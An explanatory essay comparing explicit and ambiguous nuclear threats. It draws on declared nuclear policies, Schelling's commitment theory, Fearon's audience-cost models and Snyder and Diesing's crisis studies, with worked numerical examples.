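# Explicit and ambiguous nuclear threats: which deter and coerce better

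## What explicit and ambiguous nuclear threats are

A nuclear threat is a state's warning to another state that it may use nuclear weapons unless the other state takes or avoids some action. In an explicit threat, a leader names nuclear weapons as the response to a stated act. In an ambiguous threat, a leader hints at nuclear use but leaves unclear the response, the act that would trigger it, or both. Governments have mostly preferred ambiguous threats, and scholars disagree about whether these are less effective.

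William Perry, the US secretary of defense, gave a compact example in March 1996, in written testimony to the Senate about the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The United States would "choose not to specify in detail" how it would answer a chemical attack, Perry wrote, but any country foolish enough to launch one would meet a response that was "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating". The political scientist Scott Sagan (2000), in *The Commitment Trap*, opens with this passage. It expresses a US policy that officials call calculated ambiguity: they deliberately do not say whether they would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. (James Baker, a former secretary of state, coined the phrase for the US warnings to Iraq in 1991.)

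Perry clearly stated the red line, the act that would bring punishment, as using chemical weapons against the United States. He also made clear that a response would come and that it would be enormous. But he didn't mention nuclear weapons, give a target or a date, or explain whether a few gas shells on a remote base would bring the same response as an attack on a city. A foreign general reading the testimony could have expected either weeks of conventional bombing or a nuclear strike.

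The omission was deliberate. In written answers printed in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1997), the Defense Department repeated the formula and added Perry's remark that in every situation he had seen so far, the United States could respond devastatingly without nuclear weapons, "but we would not forswear that possibility". The United States had also pledged in 1995 not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), except those that attacked in alliance with a nuclear power. An open nuclear threat against a country that had only chemical weapons would have contradicted this pledge, while a hint only strained it. William Cohen, Perry's successor, defended the policy in 1998 by saying it kept adversaries "unsure of what our response would be".

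### What a threat can leave open

Perry stated the trigger and left the response open, but other officials have done the reverse. George Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, recounts an interview from the 1986–87 India–Pakistan crisis, in which a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told an Indian journalist that Pakistan "shall use the bomb if our existence is threatened". The leader named the weapon, but India had to guess whether losing a province, or just one border town, would count as a threat to Pakistan's existence.

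A threat can also leave its timing open. In September 1969, six months after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along their border river, the London *Evening News* published an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet writer linked to the KGB. Louis wrote that Soviet nuclear installations were aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of a decision to strike only afterwards. He closed by reporting "no noticeable preparations for war" in Moscow, which left Beijing unsure how likely a strike was. Officials usually create this uncertainty about likelihood through their choice of verb, saying that a state *may* respond, *reserves the right* to respond, or will *consider* all options.

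A leader who makes an explicit threat specifies what would trigger a response and what that response would be, and can also set a deadline. The target still has to guess whether the leader will follow through, and much of the scholarly dispute is about how much explicit wording changes that guess.

### From silence to a named response

At one end of the range, a state owns nuclear weapons and says nothing about them. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1956 that "overt threats have become unnecessary" because every calculation of risk would have to include the Soviet arsenal anyway. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann quote him in *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, but reject his view. According to a related idea, existential deterrence, nobody can be sure a nuclear power would not retaliate, and this doubt restrains attackers even if nobody makes a threat.

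The next category is what Perkovich calls allusions, remarks that only bring nuclear weapons to mind. Two weeks before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin said at a press conference that Russia was "one of the world's leading nuclear powers". Donald Trump told Kim Jong Un in 2018 that his own nuclear button was bigger and, unlike Kim's, worked. When Putin warned of unprecedented consequences at the start of the invasion, the French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, replied that the Atlantic alliance was a nuclear alliance too, adding, "That is all I will say about this". In these allusions, none of the three men tied nuclear use to a particular act.

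States can hint at a nuclear threat without words, as Emmanuel Macron did in March 2022 when he sent two more nuclear-armed submarines to join the one that France always keeps at sea. He did not announce the move, but he meant the Russians to notice it. Perkovich calls this a gesture and distinguishes it from a preparation, which is a step towards firing. Outsiders find the two hard to tell apart, since a state that disperses its missiles may be getting ready to launch them or trying to protect them from attack.

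The phrase "all options are on the table" implicitly includes nuclear weapons, but Perkovich would not count it as a nuclear threat unless specific words from the head of state and physical preparations backed it up. Perry went further by tying his warning to a named act, the use of chemical weapons, but he did not name the punishment. General Norman Schwarzkopf wanted to send Baghdad a fully explicit threat before the 1991 Gulf War: "if you use chemicals, we're going to use nuclear weapons on you". The administration chose not to make such a direct threat.

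An explicit nuclear threat is not necessarily more dangerous than an ambiguous one. Perkovich judges how serious a threat is by whether it came from the person who can order a launch, whether it carried a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether the state had to act at once. In his speech of 21 September 2022, Putin made an ambiguous threat when he promised to use "all weapon systems available to us" without naming nuclear weapons in that sentence. Perkovich still rates it as the only serious Russian nuclear threat of the war up to the end of 2024, because Russian forces were retreating and US intelligence had reasons for alarm besides the speech.

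Writers looking at the same historical record can disagree about which events were nuclear threats because they define the term differently. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, wrote that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. Richard Betts, who counted any official suggestion that nuclear weapons might be used if a dispute did not end acceptably, found US threats in 1973 and 1980.

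### The vocabulary

*Deterrence* means using a threat to keep someone from doing something, as Perry hoped to prevent chemical attacks. *Compellence* means using a threat to make someone do something or undo what they have done. Moscow's hints in 1969 were compellence if they were meant to push Beijing into negotiations, as Michael Gerson concluded in a study of the crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann use "coercion" only for compellence, while other writers use it for both.

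The distinction matters because nuclear threats seem to work better for deterrence than for coercion. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a nuclear strike could destroy the city or territory in dispute. Carrying out the threat would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and a state making demands of another seldom has its own survival at stake. China had nuclear weapons in 1979 but still could not compel Vietnam to end its invasion of Cambodia. Adversaries know that a state defending itself against destruction has far more reason to accept the consequences of nuclear use.

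*Credibility* is how likely the target thinks it is that the threatening state will carry out its threat. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own capital is far more credible than a threat to destroy a city over fishing rights. *Effectiveness* is whether the target gives way. A credible threat can still be ineffective, because a ruler who believes it may defy it if he expects to be overthrown for yielding. *Resolve* is how much a state is willing to suffer or risk to get its way. A country defending its own territory will usually have more resolve than a country demanding a neighbour's.

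Targets cannot observe resolve directly, and leaders have reason to exaggerate it. A *bluff* is a threat that its maker does not intend to carry out. The Soviet hints of 1969 look like a bluff, since Gerson found no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike. *Cheap talk* is a statement that takes no sacrifice or risk to make, so a bluffer can make it as easily as a determined leader. Mao Zedong described something similar when he likened one attempt to scare Nikita Khrushchev to firing empty cannons.

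A *costly signal* is an act or statement that a state lacking resolve would find too risky or damaging to imitate. Ordering a nuclear alert during a crisis can be one, because it adds to the danger and reduces the leader's control, which a leader who cared little about the dispute would rather avoid. A public promise can be another if breaking it would bring an audience cost, the extra political damage a leader suffers for threatening and then backing down.

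### When a threat deters

Sagan gives the basic condition. A threat deters when the cost of the punishment, multiplied by the probability that the target assigns to it, exceeds what the target expects to gain by acting. With *p* for the believed probability, *C* for the cost and *G* for the gain:

*p* × *C* > *G*, or equivalently *p* > *G* / *C*

Suppose a government would gain 10 from seizing an island and lose 100 in a nuclear strike. The threat of a strike deters the government if it puts the chance of one above 10%. If the loss is 1,000, a chance above 1% is enough. If the gain is 60 and the loss is 100, the government must put the chance above 60%, so the threat fails if it puts the chance at 40%, even though that is very high by nuclear standards.

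Sagan argues that deterrence requires only an expected cost that the attacker finds unacceptable, contrary to the common claim that it requires uncertainty. Leaving the response open can therefore strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on whether it raises or lowers the attacker's estimate of that cost.

An ambiguous threat also combines several possible punishments. Suppose the government considering seizing the island sees a 50% chance of conventional bombing, which would mean a loss of 15, a 5% chance of a nuclear strike, which would mean a loss of 100, and otherwise no response. The expected loss is 7.5 plus 5, or 12.5, which is more than the gain of 10. The government is therefore deterred, although neither danger would have been enough alone. A historian who later finds that the warning worked will have trouble telling how much its nuclear part contributed.

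The formula assumes that a target that holds back will be safer. If the target expects a strike whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to hold back, so *p* should be the *extra* probability of punishment that comes from acting. The formula also assumes that leaders weigh threats by multiplying probability by consequence. Perkovich doubts that they do, at least here. He thinks leaders manipulate a horror of nuclear war that this calculation does not capture. If he is right, a threat that looks too improbable under the formula may still frighten people.

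Then there is the matter of where *p* comes from. Sagan lists five things that an adversary can weigh:

- the interests that the threatening state has at stake
- the damage it would suffer from counter-retaliation
- its leader's general reputation for toughness
- the legitimacy of the nuclear response in the eyes of the world
- the reputation that the leader would lose by not following through

An adversary can estimate the first four before anyone makes a threat. It will also discount what a leader claims about them in a crisis, because a bluffer would claim the same. Sagan concludes that a threat, explicit or ambiguous, can add to credibility only through the last item, by giving the leader something to lose. He argues this from logic and concedes that the historical evidence on nuclear threats against chemical and biological attack is thin.

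### Official wording in 2026

Most nuclear powers publish some kind of standing threat, and they differ mainly in how much they disclose about what would trigger it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) contains the texts of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises.

China discloses the most about what would trigger its use of nuclear weapons. In its 2019 defence white paper, it promises not to use them first "at any time and under any circumstances". It repeated that commitment in its arms control white paper of November 2025 and, according to China Daily, in a 2026 report for the NPT review conference. Taken at its word, China would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. It does not say how large its counterattack would be.

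India's published doctrine, from January 2003, is close to China's on first use but more explicit about the response. India says it will answer a nuclear attack on its territory or forces with massive nuclear retaliation. For a major chemical or biological attack, it only retains the option of a nuclear response, which is much the same ambiguity as Perry's. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, slightly weakened the no-first-use commitment by saying that its future would depend on circumstances.

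Russia explicitly names nuclear weapons and lists what could trigger their use. Under the doctrine it adopted in November 2024, it "reserves the right" to use them in response to an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction on itself or its allies, or a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Other conditions include reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. These triggers are less explicit than they look, because it is unclear what makes a threat critical or how many drones make a launch massive. The doctrine also lists uncertainty about the "scale, time, and place" of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence, a few paragraphs after it commits Russia to convincing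 adversaries that retaliation is inevitable. Russia's report for the 2026 NPT conference changed little. *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary on the report, points out that much of it repeats earlier policy documents.

The United States still relies on language from Trump's first term. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allows for nuclear use in "extreme circumstances", which may include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks on, for example, the population, infrastructure or warning systems. The review openly seeks to "retain some ambiguity regarding the precise circumstances", and the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) quotes this line with approval. The review is much blunter towards North Korea, stating that a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would mean the end of the Kim regime, though it does not specify by what means.

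Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told the Senate in March 2026 that there would be no formal new posture review and that the first-term declaratory policy was "very good" (Arms Control Today, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August, Colby and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that the policy's wording would not change, but they also previewed a review that will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes (Xiaodon Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026).

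Britain keeps its nuclear threats ambiguous as a matter of policy. *The UK’s nuclear deterrent* (2026), a government guide whose policy statements date from July 2025, commits the country to "deliberate ambiguity about precisely when, how, and at what scale" it would contemplate nuclear use. The only limit it states there is "extreme circumstances of self-defence", which include the defence of NATO allies. The government argued in its 2025 defence review that this ambiguity complicates a potential aggressor's calculations.

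France is the least explicit about what would trigger a nuclear response. Its weapons protect its "vital interests", which no president has ever listed. "Our red lines are not clear. They cannot be", Macron said in March 2026, in a speech that offered European partners a larger part in French deterrence but no guarantee. In his view, a rigid guarantee would lower the nuclear threshold and leave adversaries less uncertain. France is more explicit than Britain about how it would respond. If an attacker misjudged French interests, France might first launch a single nuclear warning strike, which it would not repeat. It backs that warning with the threat of "unacceptable damage".

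All of these governments have therefore left something open, including the two that are clearest about the trigger. Scholars disagree about whether they should. One school holds that explicit threats work better, because a leader who has publicly named the punishment cannot easily back down and the target knows it. Another holds that ambiguous threats work well enough, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening, and that they leave the leader a way out. Sagan argues that ambiguous threats can also commit a leader, because a president who only hinted at using nuclear weapons may still feel compelled to use them. He calls this danger the commitment trap.

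## How a public commitment makes a threat believable

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. A state with a secure second-strike capability has enough well-protected weapons to retaliate even after absorbing an attack. In *Delegating Destruction*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) call a strike on such a state irrational, since it would very likely lead to the attacker's own destruction. The target can work this out too, so in the condition *p* × *C* > *G*, it may put the probability *p* close to zero even though the cost *C* is enormous.

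A threat is hardest to believe when a state threatens to fight for something other than its own territory. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California. But he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire missiles at Russia to defend France.

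Dan Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, explains how doubt that a threat would be carried out shaped the debate over massive retaliation. Under this policy, which US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced in 1954, the United States threatened general nuclear war in response to even minor aggression against its allies. Critics replied that a president facing such aggression would have to choose between suicide and surrender. If Moscow expected the president to surrender the ally's territory, the threat would not deter an attack.

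### Giving up the power to retreat

Schelling argued that a state can gain by giving up its own freedom to retreat. He first published the argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and developed it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

An army can make its threat to fight believable by burning the bridge behind it, which is an old tactic. The enemy may keep advancing if it hopes the army will run, but once the bridge is gone the army can only fight, and the enemy has to decide whether it wants that fight. The Greek commander Xenophon did something similar when he placed his soldiers with their backs to a ravine they could not cross.

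The best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver gains 10 points for winning, loses 10 for swerving alone, loses 100 in a crash, and gets nothing if both swerve. A driver should then keep going only if more than 90% sure that the other will swerve. If one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, the other sees that the first can no longer swerve. The second driver will now lose 10 points by swerving or 100 by going straight, and so swerves. The first driver wins by giving up the ability to steer, which would otherwise only have made their position worse.

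Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it happen and still has time to turn. If both drivers do it at once, they crash. Schelling attached similar conditions to nuclear threats. He wrote that it would make sense for the United States to leave itself no choice but to retaliate if it could be sure that the Soviets understood the consequences and would have control over themselves.

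Governments have trouble visibly giving up the option to back down from a threat. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that this might frighten somebody, but thought a country spending 50 billion dollars a year on defence should get "something a little less idiosyncratic". A computer that could launch missiles by itself would come closer to removing the option to back down, and Schwartz and Horowitz test how people respond to threats of that kind.

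A state can also leave itself able to retreat but make retreat very damaging. The Americans had about 7,000 soldiers in West Berlin, far too few to stop the Soviet army. Schelling wrote that these soldiers could die in a way that would make it impossible for the United States not to respond.

Public statements can help make a threat believable. In 1955 Congress passed the Formosa resolution, which backed the defence of Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Schelling read the resolution and the accompanying treaty as a public ceremony performed mainly for the Soviet bloc. Its purpose was to oblige the United States to defend the island, because abandoning it would now bring an intolerable loss of prestige. He made a related point about President Kennedy's speech of 22 October 1962, which promised that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba would bring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet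 Union". This promise fit poorly with Kennedy's own policy of keeping military responses in proportion, but Schelling thought that announcing it must have made full-scale war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

He did not think that talk was generally enough. A government that made solemn promises about every small piece of the world would make all of them less believable. Such promises have force because they depend on one another. If a state fails to react in one place, its adversaries will no longer believe it will react elsewhere.

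In discussing Berlin, Schelling argued that a loosely defined commitment gives the opponent reason to expect the side that made it to back out gracefully. The Western powers' commitment to the sharply defined part of the city they occupied was credible, but their commitment to Berlin as a whole was weaker. When the Wall went up, they could interpret their obligation as not requiring force, and Schelling suspected that the Soviets had anticipated this.

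Schelling was less troubled by an unspecified response. The West had not said exactly what it would do if Soviet troops attacked West Berlin. It threatened to start a process that might quickly get out of hand, and he thought the threat worked. Perry's warning about chemical weapons also had a clear trigger and left the response open. Schelling's reasoning therefore gives less support to explicit nuclear threats than his enthusiasm for cutting off one's own retreat might suggest.

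### Fearon's model of a public crisis

Schelling described how a leader might make backing down more damaging, but he left open how the target should interpret this, since a leader who lacked resolve could try it too. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon modeled this problem formally, treating a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever holds out longer.

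Two leaders want the same prize, such as a border province. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which in the model means holding firm while the public confrontation continues. The crisis ends as soon as one of them attacks or backs down. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, sets out the payoffs as follows:

- If one leader backs down, the other receives the prize, worth *v*.
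- The leader who backs down after time *t* pays an audience cost of *c* × *t*, where *c* is the rate at which this cost grows.
- If either attacks before the other backs down, there is a war, and each leader loses *w*, the cost of fighting minus whatever fighting is expected to gain.

Each leader knows their own *w* but only how likely the different values of the other's *w* are. In the model, resolve means having a low *w*. A leader has a low *w* if they privately think that war would go well or care a great deal about the province.

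The audience cost is separate from the loss of the province. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that Fearon assumed a leader loses the same amount on the issue itself whether the concession comes on the first day or after a month of escalation. He based the audience cost on what he saw as a historical norm, that a leader who sends troops and then concedes suffers more at home than one who concedes at once.

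At first, then, backing down is cheap. As the confrontation goes on, the audience cost grows until it equals the cost of war, at

*t* = *w* / *c*

After this moment the leader would rather fight than retreat, a state called lock-in, even though the value of the province and the strength of the armies have not changed.

Suppose that each of two states would lose 30 in a war. State A's audience cost rises by 3 a day and state B's by 1 a day, and assume for now that both leaders know these numbers. Backing down becomes as bad as war for A on day 10, but for B only on day 30. On day 10, B knows that A will now attack rather than back down. B therefore backs down, since it would lose 10 by doing so and 30 in a war. But B can foresee this from the start, so it concedes on day 0 and avoids losing the 10. A gets the province without fighting because its public would punish a retreat more harshly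 than B's would.

In Fearon's full model, the leaders do not know each other's cost of war, so each must infer it from what the other does. Audience costs make this possible. If retreat carried no penalty, a bluffer could hold out until the last moment and lose nothing, so holding out would prove little. When the penalty for retreat grows every day, leaders with a high cost of war have reason to give up early, so those who remain are more likely to be willing to fight.

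War can still happen if both sides lock in before they have learned enough. Suppose A's cost of war is 30, as before, but B's is secretly 6. B locks in on day 6. A does not know that B has locked in and holds out, hoping B will give way, until A locks in too on day 10. Each leader now prefers fighting to retreating, though each would have done better to concede on the first day, when it would have cost nothing.

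In Fearon's model, observable military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because leaders have already considered them in deciding whether to start it. The outcome then depends on whose audience costs grow faster. Fearon concluded that democracies have an advantage because their leaders answer to a stronger domestic audience. Applied to nuclear threats, this would make a public threat from Washington more believable than the same words from Moscow or Pyongyang, other things being equal.

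Özyurt shows that this conclusion depends on how one models resolve. In the revised game, some leaders are stubborn and never back down, however bad war would be, while the rest may imitate them. A state whose audience costs grow quickly loses a lot by waiting, which gives its opponent a good reason to hold out. The state will keep waiting only if its opponent is fairly likely to back down at any moment. When the opponent doesn't back down, this is strong evidence that it is stubborn, so the state whose audience costs grow more slowly gains a reputation for stubbornness sooner.

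If *z* is the chance that a leader is stubborn, the state with the milder public has the advantage when

*z* / (1 − *z*) > *v* / *w*

If the prize is worth 20 and the loss from war is 100, the advantage shifts to the other side once the chance of stubbornness passes one in six. If the loss is 2,000, a 1% chance is enough. Nuclear war makes this loss, *w*, very large, so a harsher public might not help in a nuclear crisis.

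The result concerns how fast audience costs grow. Özyurt finds that a higher *level* of audience cost always helps. An explicit nuclear threat at the start of a crisis seems closer to this case, because it immediately adds a large penalty for backing down.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In the 1994 model, audience costs grow as a crisis continues. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, studied a simpler case in which a leader sends one signal and chooses how costly to make it. The leader can tie hands by creating an audience cost that applies only if the leader later backs down. Or the leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, which uses up the money whatever happens next.

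Write *V* for the value of the thing in dispute, *W* for the leader's payoff from fighting (usually negative) and *m* for the size of the signal. The leader's payoffs are then:

| What happens | Sinking costs | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| The target does not challenge | *V* − *m* | *V* |
| The target challenges and the leader fights | *W* − *m* | *W* |
| The target challenges and the leader backs down | −*m* | −*m* |

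In the column for sinking costs, the leader has lost *m* in every row, so the loss does not affect the choice between fighting and backing down. The leader fights only if *W* is above zero, just as without the signal. The signal can persuade the target only because an irresolute leader would not have given up *m* to send it.

With tied hands, the leader compares *W* with −*m*. A large enough *m* makes fighting the better choice even for a leader who would otherwise have backed down. The signal can therefore change what the leader does, as well as reveal what the leader already planned to do. The leader also loses nothing by sending the signal if it works, as the top row shows.

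This is why Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands. Suppose a resolved leader values the disputed island at 50 and an unresolved one at 20. The resolved leader has to sink at least 20 to stop the unresolved one from copying the signal, and so gains at most 30 from a success. A leader who ties hands and deters the target keeps the full 50. But tying hands also makes war more likely, because some of these leaders will meet a target that refuses to give way, and will then fight a war they would otherwise have avoided.

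Leaders do not bluff in equilibrium, when each side is responding as well as it can to the other. If a leader creates an audience cost, a political penalty for backing down, that is too small to make them fight, a target that sees this has reason to challenge. The leader could prevent the challenge by raising the penalty until backing down was no longer attractive, and the larger penalty would not hurt them if the threat succeeded. A leader who is willing to tie hands at all therefore makes the penalty large enough that they would fight if challenged. A leader who is unwilling to risk having to fight does better to stay silent. Leaders do not bluff with sunk costs either, because a leader who does not intend to fight would be wasting the money.

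However, governments often make half-committed threats, as Fearon conceded in the same article. Leaders often say or do things with "ambiguous but potentially threatening implications", as Snyder and Borghard quote him, and then back down. He classed this as a form of bluffing that should not occur in his signalling game. He suggested that leaders might keep their threats ambiguous to avoid challenging the opponent's reputation, upsetting doves at home, or giving a hawkish ally an excuse to start a fight.

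That is a large concession here, because most nuclear threats are ambiguous. The model shows why a leader who wants maximum credibility should avoid ambiguous threats, but it doesn't explain why leaders so rarely do.

Real signals also tend to mix the two types. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens but also raises the chance of winning a war. This makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down, so mobilising ties the state's hands even without an audience. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible again.

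Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two types. Installment costs are ones that the state will have to keep paying, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Reducible costs are ones that it has already paid but can partly recover by carrying out the threat. Quek also tested all four types in experiments. For tied hands, a small cost of backing down made a threat no more credible than no cost, while a large cost made it much more credible. A controlled experiment cannot establish that targets of nuclear threats reason in the same way, but if they do, an ambiguous threat that creates only a mild audience cost could be little more credible than one that creates none.

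### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show what an explicit threat could add. Suppose that a leader's payoff from fighting is equally likely to be any value from −100 to +20, and that only the leader knows the true value. The leader's payoff from backing down is 0 if the leader has made no threat, −10 after an ambiguous threat and −40 after an explicit one.

If the target defies the leader, the leader fights when fighting has a higher payoff than backing down. Without a threat, backing down has a payoff of zero, so the leader fights only when the payoff from fighting is above zero. That payoff can fall anywhere from −100 to +20, and 20 of those 120 points are above zero, so the leader fights in 17% of cases. After an explicit threat, backing down has a payoff of −40. The leader then fights whenever the payoff from fighting is above −40, which covers 60 of the 120 points,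 or 50% of cases.

| Threat | Cost of backing down | Leader fights if payoff is above | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Ambiguous | 10 | −10 | 25% |
| Explicit | 40 | −40 | 50% |

If the target would lose 100 in the fight, silence deters it from seizing anything it values at less than about 17. An ambiguous threat raises that threshold to 25, and an explicit threat raises it to 50.

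This increase is the lock-in effect, calculated as if threats were assigned to leaders at random rather than chosen by them. The commitment that adds credibility also makes some leaders worse off if the target defies them. Leaders whose payoff from fighting lies between −40 and 0 would have stayed out if they had said nothing, but they fight after making an explicit threat. They lose 20 on average by fighting, which is better than losing 40 by retreating.

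In reality leaders choose whether and how to threaten, and this produces a second effect, selection. Suppose success is worth 20 to the leader and half of all targets give way to any threat. A leader who bluffs with an explicit threat has an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 40, an average loss of 10, and so will prefer to say nothing. An ambiguous bluff is worth trying, because it has an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10, an average gain of 5.

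Leaders who would carry out an explicit threat must also decide whether making it is worth the risk. With these numbers, it is worth it only if their payoff from fighting is above −20. The third of all leaders with payoffs between −20 and +20 meet this condition, and all of them would fight. A target that hears an explicit threat and understands the leader's incentives should therefore put the chance of a fight at 100%, compared with 50% from lock-in alone.

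Every leader in the example gains on average by making an ambiguous threat, including those who don't mean it. So the target learns nothing about which sort of leader it faces, and its estimate stays at 25%. Targets that realised this would presumably defy more ambiguous threats, and if fewer than a third of targets gave way, leaders would no longer gain by bluffing. Leaders can bluff here because the example fixes the cost of an ambiguous threat at 10, whereas Fearon let leaders raise it as far as they liked.

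Half of the leaders who choose to make explicit threats here have a payoff above zero and would have fought without the threat, while the rest fight only because they made it. A historian who found that leaders always carried out explicit threats could not tell from this whether a particular leader would have fought anyway, or how much the wording had changed anyone's behaviour.

The example also assumes that war is not much worse than political embarrassment. If the payoff from fighting could instead be as low as −1,000, which is closer to a nuclear war, the leader would fight in 2% of cases with no threat, 3% after an ambiguous threat and 6% after an explicit one, again ignoring selection. Losing office or reputation is far less serious than the destruction of a country, so audience costs alone can do little to commit a leader to a suicidal strike. They are more likely to work where the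 nuclear response would be limited or the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

However, a target that stood to lose 1,000 itself would be easy to deter. In this example, even silence creates a 2% chance of a strike, which is enough to deter the target from seizing anything worth less than about 20. This gives some support to the view that ambiguous threats are good enough, but it relies on an even spread of payoffs, which generously assumes that one leader in fifty would prefer such a war to backing down.

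### What the theory needs

An explicit threat binds a leader in the way Fearon describes only if the public punishes leaders for making a threat and then dropping it. It isn't enough for voters to dislike losing the province, or weakness in general, because a leader who had said nothing would suffer for those things too. Scholars have given different reasons why voters might object to a broken threat: it may damage the country's credibility, offend national honour or suggest that the leader is incompetent. The public also has to be able to tell that the leader broke the threat, which is easier if the leader said which act would bring which punishment.

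For a public commitment to make a threat believable, the political punishment for backing down must be large enough to compete with the harm from fighting. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager (2011) compared the political damage from backing down after a threat with the damage from the leader's other options, including war. Audience costs could be so large, relative to the fall in approval from fighting, that in some circumstances a president would certainly prefer an unwinnable war. This supports the idea of lock-in, but approval ratings measure only the political side of the choice. A president facing possible nuclear retaliation against American cities would also have to consider the deaths and destruction.

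The target also has to know that voters would learn of a broken threat and punish the leader for it. A foreign ruler who thinks that the president controls the newspapers, or that American voters forget quickly, will see no reason to believe a public threat more than a private one. Even a sincere warning may fail to get through. Schelling's example is China's attempt in 1950 to warn that it would fight if American forces occupied all of North Korea. The Americans missed the message, misunderstood it or did not believe it, and kept advancing.

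Finally, leaders have to be willing to bind themselves. Fearon thought that they should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs, despite the greater risk of war. Reiter argues that they do the opposite, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders in the crises since 1945 almost always tried to keep their options open. Dulles did so even in his 1954 article explaining massive retaliation, where he proposed that the United States not let an enemy know in advance when, where or how it would respond.

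## Why leaders keep threats ambiguous

In Fearon's models, leaders have good reason to make their threats explicit, but in practice they seldom do. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing offered an explanation in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), a comparison of twentieth-century crises.

Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing accepted that the clearest threats tend to be the most credible, but they found no "committing threats" in the crises they studied. These are threats that bind a previously unbound leader by staking the leader's honour or reputation on carrying them out, which is the same idea as "tying hands". Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard later built on this finding in their critique of audience cost theory.

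Some leaders in these crises did issue plain ultimatums, but almost all of them had already resolved to fight, and some wanted the ultimatum to justify an attack. In the worked example above, half of the leaders who chose an explicit threat fought only because of what they had said. Snyder and Diesing's evidence suggests that leaders hardly ever fight for that reason alone. An explicit threat could still be worth believing, since mostly determined leaders make them, but it would reveal a leader's resolve without adding much to it.

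Leaders warned of unspecified "grave consequences" far more often than they made explicit threats. Pure bluffs were very rare, and leaders who bluffed made vague threats, as Germany did towards France over Morocco in 1905. Some of the crises predate nuclear weapons, so the findings concern threats of war in general.

### Pressing and probing

Snyder and Diesing argue that leaders want a threat both to press the opponent and to show how much risk the opponent is willing to run. Pressure works best when leaders stake their reputation on a clear demand, but they also need to be able to stop once they learn how much risk the opponent will accept. A leader who commits fully at the start learns this too late to act on it.

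Suppose a government wants a rival to withdraw from a border town that is worth 20 to it, and a war would cost it 100. An explicit threat locks the government in, so a refusal means war. If the rival has a 70% chance of giving way, the government can expect

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16

and does better to keep quiet. A vague warning might work only 40% of the time, but if it fails the government can drop the matter at a political cost of, say, 5. It can then expect

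0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5

The explicit threat is the better choice only when the government is more than 87.5% sure that the rival will give way to it. If war would mean a loss of 1,000, the government has to be about 98.5% sure. Few governments know their rivals that well when a crisis begins, but they can learn more by giving a vague warning and watching whether the rival quietly pulls back a few units or sends more.

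Another drawback of explicit threats is that they can put the target's honour at stake too. A ruler who might have yielded to a hint may refuse to be seen obeying an ultimatum.

A leader who has made a vague threat and wants to drop it has several excuses available, which Snyder and Borghard collect from the 1977 book:

- The opponent's act was not the kind that the threat covered. The missiles, for example, are not offensive ones.
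- The opponent has given up something else in return, such as part of Cameroon in exchange for Morocco.
- The government has already carried out the threat in some cheap form, such as boycotting the opponent's Olympics.
- The response will come later or by another route, such as a bigger defence budget.

The opponent can also help the retreat look small, for instance by promising that this is its last demand, as Hitler did.

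Perry's wording allowed an excuse particular to nuclear threats. A president could have answered a chemical attack with weeks of conventional bombing and truthfully called this the devastating response Perry had promised. But a target can foresee such excuses as easily as the leader can, and if it does, it will take the threat less seriously.

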